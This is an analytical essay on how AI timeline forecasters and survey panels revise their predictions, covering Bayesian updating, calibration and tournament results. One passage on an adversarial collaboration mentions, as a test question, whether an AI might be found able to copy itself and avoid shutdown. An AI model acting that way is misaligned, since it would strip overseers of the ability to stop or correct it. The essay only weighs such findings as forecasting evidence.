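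The forecasters also adjust their models' results before publishing a date. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that their overall views rest partly on modelling and partly on intuition. In April 2025, Lifland moved his median for a superhuman coder to 2030 because he suspected that his models had missed something, and he later thought he had been right to do so. Such adjustments can improve a forecast, but they also let a forecaster's earlier view directly influence the new date. A researcher could test whether the adjustments consistently favour the earlier view by comparing each model's result with the published date.

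### How much should the November report have moved them?

According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from their report, saying it could help competitors. Without that evidence, outsiders can't calculate how large the November revision should have been, so the actual revision is harder to judge.

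By contrast, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than influential forecasts imply. He reports that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict. He also notes that Anthropic has not released equally detailed data. Someone who expects advanced AI soon can give more weight to METR's findings at Anthropic, and a sceptic to the OpenAI data. People with opposing views on capital punishment likewise gave more weight to whichever of the two studies supported them, but here each side also has defensible reasons for its choice.

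In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi says many forecasters instead under-reacted. He thinks the new dates move in the right direction, but that people should have made much of the change months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their faster pace. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in a document released with a new model six weeks before the METR report.

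That document came out after the August forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo may have taken it into account at once but not published a new forecast until November, or they may have ignored it until METR's report. Quarterly updates don't show which happened. A private log of dated probabilities would show when their views changed.

### Why six revisions are too few

The table shows six revisions by Kokotajlo between April 2025 and November 2026: three of his AGI date, two of his automated coder date and one of his superhuman AI researcher date. He also moved his AGI date sooner in April 2026, but in the same update as his automated coder date, so counting it separately would add little. The first three revisions were later and the last three sooner, so four of the five consecutive pairs moved in the same direction. Reacting slowly to news could produce this pattern, but if each revision were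 equally likely to go either way, at least four of the five pairs would match about 19% of the time.

Even that calculation overstates the strength of the evidence. A coherent forecaster's median isn't equally likely to move in either direction, because an uneventful year tends to push it later, as in the example with a constant yearly hazard. The six revisions also concern three different milestones and came at irregular intervals. Two people who share models and evidence add much less information than two independent forecasters would.

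A better test would use probabilities for a fixed date. The AI Futures Project's website has complete distributions from several updates, from which a researcher could read each man's probability of an automated coder by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo's was below 50% in January 2026, above 50% in April, and between 50% and 90% in August. These updates would still give only two revisions per person, and the condition changed before the second. A test for a return to stance would also need a separate measure of each man's general view, ideally from before 2025.

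### Larger groups who answered again

*Forecasting AI Progress* describes the first survey on AI progress to recontact earlier respondents. In 2019, the researchers wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues. They received 84 replies and could match 49 people's forecasts of high-level machine intelligence with their earlier answers. They kept the 2016 wording of the question and gave each person the same format as before.

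The group's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. Part of this shift could have occurred even if everyone had repeated their old answers, because both formats counted years from the day of the survey and more than three years had passed. Someone who answered "in 40 years" both times would have moved her date from 2056 to 2059. The remaining shift of about 11 years was substantial, but with only 49 people it could easily have been due to chance. A test of the average change within each person also found no significant difference.

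When the researchers tested the two formats separately, the p-value was 0.03 for people who gave probabilities for fixed years and 0.86 for people who gave years for fixed probabilities. With two tests, there is about a 6% chance that at least one p-value would be 0.03 or lower by luck alone. The 0.03 result is therefore weak evidence that people changed their minds, and it doesn't show why they might have.

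The people who replied may also have differed from those who didn't. Their 2016 forecasts gave a date of 2062, compared with 2058 for the whole 2016 group by the same method. Only 14% of those who replied had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't, and researchers educated in Asia tended to give much earlier dates. A test of several traits together found no clear difference, but comparing everyone in 2016 with the 49 people in 2019 would have mixed changes in people's forecasts with changes in who was in the group.

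A researcher could use the 49 pairs to test for entrenchment by checking whether people who gave late dates moved them later and people who gave early dates moved them earlier. But noise could hide entrenchment, and two rounds are too few to correct for that noise. Two rounds are also too few to show that people returned to a stance, unless there is a separate measure of the stance.

The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) also asked a very similar set of members twice about when AGI would arrive. They first gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100, and their second forecasts were somewhat higher. The group noted that members who considered AI important might have been more likely to take part. If so, the forecasts would have leaned in the same direction from the start, and the group's average would hide this. Each member's two forecasts and general view of AI would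 be more useful for detecting drift.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is much larger. In it, 264 people answered one question about AI's effects on society twice, so a researcher can see how each person's answer changed. If the changes on a probability question had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average change across that many people would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, and a researcher could reliably detect an average shift of a few points.

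Detecting entrenchment would be harder. Suppose people's ratings typically lie about 20 points from the average and their revisions differ by about 10 points. The slope of the revisions on the earlier ratings would then have a standard error of about 0.03, so even a true slope of 0.05 would often be indistinguishable from chance. Noise and the use of a single claim would also distort the slope. The panel needs more rounds, several claims, and a measure of each member's stance before the first round.

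The panel's AGI dates are also hard to interpret because they are conditional on arrival before 2100. If a member gives a 60% chance of arrival before 2100, her median date is the year by which she gives AGI a 30% chance of having arrived. Suppose she later decides that AGI is more likely toward the end of the century, and raises her overall chance to 80% without changing her view of the next few decades. Her median is now the year by which she gives AGI a 40% chance, which is later. A reader who saw only the dates would conclude that she had become more sceptical. To interpret a change in the date, a researcher therefore needs both the date and the probability of arrival before 2100 from the same person.

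### Surveys and websites with changing respondents

Grace and colleagues' surveys draw on new groups of machine learning researchers. In the 2016 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, 45 years away. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and, according to the news site Portfolio, 2042 in the latest round.

The 13-year drop in forecasts of advanced AI between 2022 and 2023 was too large for the passage of time to explain, and it came just after ChatGPT had made language models famous. But the 2022 survey invited researchers who had published at two conferences, while the 2023 survey covered six conferences and journals. The change may well reflect evidence, but the dates alone don't show how many individual researchers changed their minds or whether any drifted toward a personal stance. If the organisers recontacted some respondents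 in each round, they could separate revised forecasts from changes in who was surveyed.

The way researchers combine the answers also affects the forecast date. The original analysis of the 2016 survey averaged everyone's probabilities for each year and gave a date of 2061. *Forecasting AI Progress* fits a curve to each person's answers and takes the medians of the curves' parameters, which gives 2058 for the same survey. A three-year difference is small for a forecast this distant, but someone comparing an old headline with a new one might mistake it for a change of opinion.

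The 2019 survey also included 296 new researchers, whose answers may reflect a form of under-reaction. They expected 13 of 18 shorter-term milestones sooner than the 2016 group did. For example, the year by which AI was given a 50% chance of writing a New York Times bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. Yet the equivalent year for human-level machine intelligence moved only from 2058 to 2060, even though the 2019 definition was easier to meet. It required machines to outperform the median worker at 90% of economically relevant tasks, while the 2016 definition required them to outperform all workers at every task.

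The researchers also found no correlation between how soon a person expected the milestones and how soon they expected human-level machine intelligence, even though machines that are much closer to writing bestsellers are probably somewhat closer to doing most other work too. People may forecast human-level machine intelligence from a general view of AI and give little weight to specific progress. Noise could also hide a real correlation, and respondents may have thought that other tasks, such as physical work, would determine when machines reach human level. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to ask the same people about both kinds of event repeatedly and check whether news that changed their milestone forecasts also changed their forecasts of human-level machine intelligence.

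An advantage of Metaculus is that all forecasters see the same question wording at any given time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows that the Metaculus community's forecast date moved later during 2025. A community median might show that forecasters as a group update slowly on news, but it can't show whether individuals return to their old views.

Individual forecasting histories on Metaculus could show whether people's forecasts of advanced AI drift. Kokotajlo made his 2018 forecast there, and Lifland made one in 2020 with a median of 2041 for "weakly general AI". A researcher with access to dated forecasts could follow everyone who actively revised at least three times, excluding old forecasts that the website carried forward. Metaculus's questions on weakly general AI and on the first AGI would need separate analyses because they have different requirements.

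### How much the question format can move a date

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues produced forecasts of 34 years in one question format and 17 in the other. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace and colleagues weight the two formats equally, so the gap does not shift the headline date between surveys as long as it stays about the same size.

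A survey that didn't do this could create a large false trend. If three-quarters of the respondents received the fixed-years format in one round and only one-quarter in the next, a simple weighted average of the two waits would fall from about 30 years to 21, even if nobody's view had changed. If a panel switched a person from one format to the other, that person's record could contain a similar jump.

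The size of the effect is uncertain. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that timelines were 57% shorter with the fixed-probabilities format, but this figure comes from a coefficient of −0.57 in a regression on the logarithm of the wait. That coefficient corresponds to multiplying the wait by e^−0.57, or about 0.57, so timelines were about 43% shorter, which is close to the halving that Grace and colleagues found.

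The two formats also require different amounts of guesswork from the researcher. Someone asked for the year with a 50% chance states a median directly, but someone asked about 10, 20 and 40 years from now may answer 5%, 15% and 30%, and the researcher then has to extend a curve beyond those answers to estimate the median. The curve in *Forecasting AI Progress* assumes that the event will happen eventually, so it gives a median date even to a respondent who thinks it may never happen. For tests of drift, it would be safer to use the probabilities respondents actually gave.

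## Whether resolved questions correct AI timelines

Nobody can score an AI timeline until the event happens or its deadline passes, but many near-term questions about AI have resolved since 2016. Forecasters can learn something from the results about how fast AI is progressing, and also whether they tend to expect too much progress or too little. Someone who learned both could correct a drifting timeline years before it resolves.

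### How far one result should move a timeline

Suppose the sceptic gives arrival by 2035 a 10% chance. She thinks there is a 20% chance that AI progress is fast and an 80% chance that it is slow, and she puts arrival by 2035 at 40% if progress is fast and 2.5% if it is slow. She gives an AI a 60% chance of reaching a certain score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems, if progress is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow.

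An AI then reaches that score. The probability of fast progress together with this result was 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12. The probability of slow progress together with it was 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24. Therefore

P(progress is fast | result) = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.24) = 33%

Her rating for 2035 should rise from 10% to 15%. If no AI had reached the score, her belief in fast progress should have fallen to 12.5% and her rating to 7%. So even a result that is twice as likely under fast progress justifies a revision of only five points, and a forecaster who moves that little may have used the evidence well.

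Ten such results would justify a far larger revision if they were independent, meaning that once she knew the speed of progress, one result would not help her predict another. But AI benchmarks often share causes. A new training method might raise scores in mathematics, coding and reading. Suppose such a method has a 62.5% chance of appearing if progress is fast and 25% if it is slow, and an AI has a 90% chance of reaching each target score with the method and 10% without it. Each result alone still has a 60% chance if progress is fast and 30% if it is slow. But two results are enough to convince her that the method exists, so the other eight add almost no evidence about the speed of progress.

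| Results so far | Belief in fast progress if results are independent | If they share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 38% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 38% |

Whether ten impressive results justify 38% or near certainty depends on how closely they are related, and the scores alone don't show that.

### Admitting a miss and keeping the timeline

A sceptical forecaster can admit that she underestimated AI on a benchmark and still leave her timeline almost unchanged, by deciding afterwards that the result was nearly as likely under slow progress as under fast progress. For example, if she now puts the result's probability under slow progress at 55% instead of 30%, her belief in fast progress rises only from 20% to 21%.

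She may have a good reason to discount a success, such as learning that the test was easier than it looked. But she will bias her forecast if she looks for such reasons only when AI does well. After one success and one failure on similar benchmarks, her belief in fast progress should be 22%. If she discounts the success in this way but gives the failure its full weight, it will be 13%. Her rating for 2035 will then move toward her old view, even though the news was balanced and she accepted every result as accurate.

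### Who was right about the near term

The machine learning researchers who answered the 2016 survey did fairly well at first. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) took their median dates for 32 tasks, such as writing a top-forty hit, and judged which tasks AI developers had publicly achieved within five and a half years. He counted ten, while the forecasts implied about nine. The Brier score was 0.19, and he calculated that it would have worsened to 0.26 or 0.27 if the researchers had expected everything 1.5 times sooner or later. *Through a Glass Darkly*, in the magazine Asterisk, also judged the forecasts "just right" overall.

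A score of 0.19 is only a little better than the 0.21 from giving every task a probability of 31%, the share that came true. Levermore himself also judged which tasks had come true. He calls these judgements somewhat subjective and would not have been surprised if the true count were anywhere from 7 to 15. He published the result on the blog of AI Impacts, which had run the survey and so had some interest in a good score.

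Forecasts made in 2022 fared worse. That year the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI later achieved.

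| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But they are clearly related, since all four reflect progress in similar systems. Together they may therefore favour the experts little more than a single outcome would, and a single outcome is two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts.

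Across all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts' errors were larger. For example, superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters may have expected slow change in both fields, which helped them on climate and hurt them on AI. Neither group's individual members beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

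The institute scored its own tournament, and much of its work is recruiting experts and superforecasters. But the AI results reflect poorly on the superforecasters, so a wish to promote them is unlikely to explain the findings.

The Forecasting Research Institute's later panel also underestimated AI progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

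A commenter on that post, apparently a reader, accepts that the forecast missed but gives the miss less weight. Earlier models had each solved only one of the 15 problems, but together they had solved three, so the five that GPT-5.2 solved added only two to what AI could already do. This is a fair point about AI as a whole, but the forecasters had been asked about the best single model, and few people would think of combining the models' scores if the forecast had been right.

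Todd (2026) makes the widest comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which covers 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. An AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to formally validate the proof.

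Todd sits on the institute's panel, and in March 2025 he published an argument that AGI might well arrive by 2030. He chose which forecasts to compare, and his finding that AI beat them supports his general position. He does report his own misses, including an August 2025 prediction that the best AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. He also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment yet.

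Some forecasts were closer than Todd's headline suggests. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the best AI scored 40.7%. Forecasts were also about right on a test of AI research skills, but 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. On a test of computer use, the forecast of 60% looked fairly close until Epoch revised the actual score from 66.3% to 72.6%.

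The choice of questions can even reverse the result. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament with prize money underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power, in the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, in economic measures. A scorer would have told them to expect faster progress after looking only at benchmarks, but slower progress after looking only at research papers.

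People who expected very fast progress have erred in the other direction, overestimating it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with the scenario they had helped to write and found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. Averaging over categories gave 58–66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75–84%. They published both ranges and preferred the lower one, which is less favourable to their scenario.

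### Whether the people who were wrong changed their views

The best evidence comes from the 264 panellists who forecast AI's effect on society twice, in mid-2025 and in spring 2026. They used a scale on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the average level they expected AI to reach by 2040:

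| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which halved the gap between the two groups. We would expect movement in this direction if they were learning from the larger misses. But the change was modest, and 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast. Another 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level, so a lot of the individual movement was probably noise or cancelled out.

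The question also concerned AI's importance in 2040, not when it would arrive. In 2026 the panel's superforecasters gave a median date of 2047 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, but the same post gives no earlier date from the same people. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median for "advanced AI" was 2060. Superforecasters in general may therefore have shortened their timelines, although the two groups had different members and answered different questions.

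Differences in wording could easily account for a shift of that size. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in a survey after the tournament, about 26% of superforecasters put the probability of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more. About 38% of them agreed with the statement that AGI would arise within 50 years, or by the end of 2072, and the two extra years can't explain the difference.

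Near-term forecasts seem to respond quickly to results. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes a survey that was open when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24% on FrontierMath. That score already exceeded the median forecast for a year later. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts, though they may not have been the same people who answered before it.

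The correction may also be incomplete. In April and May 2026, after several well-publicised misses, the panel forecast the longest software task that an AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecasts for experts, superforecasters and the public were between 3 and 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Todd describes two corrections he made by the end of 2025. He had been forecasting halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one since, and he moved to the faster one. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If an AI's score rises from 2% to 4% in a given time, a score of 10% should rise to 20% in the same time, not 12%. He says his forecasts improved after that. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, likewise reversed his opinion within a year on whether AI could forecast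 nearly as well as the best people. Both men changed their expectations of what AI could do, but someone can do that without changing their forecast of when advanced AI will arrive.

Lifland and Kokotajlo made that further step explicit, so readers can see, and dispute, how a near-term result is supposed to affect the date. Their scenario had AI going from automating all coding to far exceeding human intelligence during 2027. They calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff.

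### Months of argument, little convergence

The 2022 tournament also tested whether people change their forecasts when they hear opposing arguments. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could win prizes for reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Over the four months, the standard deviation of forecasts for the date of advanced AI fell by 38% among superforecasters and rose by 35% among AI experts. The standard deviation of forecasts on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare that AGI exists fell by 42% among superforecasters and tripled among experts, but only five experts answered, so one person could have caused most of that increase. At the end, the groups' median dates for advanced AI were still 14 years apart, at 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts.

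*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a smaller, more intensive experiment that the institute ran next, in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 sceptics about the danger from AI, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. For eight weeks the two sides read background material and held discussions online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their disagreement.

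| Median probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |

An existential catastrophe here means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to the danger after the release of GPT-4, so even the drop from 25% to 20% wasn't mainly a response to the sceptics.

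Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, helped choose the concerned participants, who may not represent worried experts in general. The forecasts were also about danger, not arrival dates. The two sides gave similar probabilities that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. They disagreed about what would follow, with the median concerned participant expecting AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045 and the median sceptic by 2450.

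Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to find questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would shift their views. Concerned participants said they would worry less if several more years passed without one. In expectation, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

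The concerned group and the sceptics would mostly respond to different news. Questions about whether researchers can make AI follow human intentions mattered most to the concerned group, while questions about lethal technologies and AI seeking power mattered most to the sceptics. Most questions resolved so far are about economic effects and progress on many AI capabilities, which would not have changed either group's views much.

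Ideal forecasters can also close the gap between them by only 5%, so a change this small doesn't necessarily show stubbornness. Suppose the sceptic, who is 20% sure that progress is fast, has a colleague who is 80% sure. They agree that the benchmark result has a probability of 60% under fast progress and 30% under slow. If the result occurs, they should move to 33% and 89%. If it doesn't, they should move to 12.5% and 70%. The gap shrinks from 60 points to 56 or 57, a reduction of roughly 5%.

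Participants in both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because when someone trustworthy changes their mind, it suggests that important new evidence has emerged. This is a reasonable way to learn, but if everyone waits for the others to change their minds first, the group can keep its old view long after the evidence has changed.

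### Adjusting a timelines survey for calibration

If well-calibrated people gave different AI timelines from poorly calibrated ones, organisers could give more weight to the well-calibrated people. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, tried to check this at three AI conferences in 2018. They asked when AI would be able to do various shares of paid human work, and also asked for the probability of four events whose outcomes were expected to be known soon. These included whether largely self-driving cars would be available by the end of 2019 and fully self-driving cars by the end of 2021.

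Some of these events were still unresolved when the researchers analysed the answers, so they used a substitute they called "naïve calibration". They flagged the 41 of 157 experts who had answered 0% or 100% to any of the four questions, reasoning that nobody without inside information should be certain about the future. They then tested whether the flag predicted experts' timelines after controlling for job, region, gender and conference.

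It did not predict the median date in any of the five scenarios. It was associated with how wide people's ranges were in the two most extreme scenarios, in which AI could do 99% of human tasks, but the paper doesn't make clear which group had the wider ranges. The conference people attended was a better predictor. Those at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates and narrower ranges, and adding the flag to the analysis changed that difference little. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the calibration results inconclusive and recommend a more careful experiment.

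The flag is a poor measure of calibration. It counts against someone who correctly gave a 0% chance of fully self-driving cars by the end of 2021, but not against someone who gave 95% and was badly wrong. The deadlines have now passed, so a researcher with the original answers could score them, though four questions are far too few to measure one person's calibration. The survey also asked each person only once, so it could show whether calibration is related to timelines but not whether feedback corrects timelines.

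### Was it reasonable to hold firm?

A forecaster who underestimated AI on several benchmarks can still have a good argument for keeping her timeline unchanged. Her timeline concerns work in the real world rather than performance on well-defined tests, and Naam found that AI handles much shorter tasks in the real world than benchmark trends suggest. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania distinguishes between predicting that AI would improve very fast and predicting that it would transform the world. He accepts that people who predicted very fast improvement were right, and says this makes the absence of rapid growth and large job losses more puzzling.

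The tournament results also give her some support. The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views of long-term risk, so the more accurate forecasters had no shared view that she ought to adopt. However, only some of the 38 questions were about AI, and the institute compared accuracy with views of risk, not AI timelines.

Her critics can reply that the same defence is available after every surprise. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* accuses Pinker, a psychologist who doubts that AI will become dangerously powerful, of finding it implausible since 2019 that AI would become more intelligent than whichever GPT model was current. The letter is openly hostile, so its summary is weak evidence of Pinker's views. But a forecaster who has been surprised several times in the same direction has reason to doubt her method,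 even if each benchmark meant little by itself. The superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% probability, so they should have given the combination of all four AI outcomes at most 2.3%, however closely the outcomes were related.

A recorded forecast also limits how a forecaster can explain a miss. If she was 80% sure of slow progress and gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance, she must have given it at most a 2.9% chance under slow progress, because 80% of 2.9% is 2.3%. She can't consistently say afterwards that slow progress made the result likely, but she can say it was just as surprising under fast progress without contradicting her forecast.

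Panels could prevent this by asking people in advance how each possible result would change their timelines. The sceptic would have said that her rating for 2035 would rise from 10% to 15% if an AI reached the benchmark score. If she then raised it only to 11.5%, she would have made 30% of the revision she predicted. Something else she learned in the meantime might justify the shortfall. But if most people fell short after surprises that contradicted their stance and not after those that supported it, that would be good evidence of bias. Participants in the adversarial collaboration have already made such predictions, and most of their questions resolve by 2030. If the institute asks them for the same forecasts again, it can compare their actual revisions with the ones they predicted.
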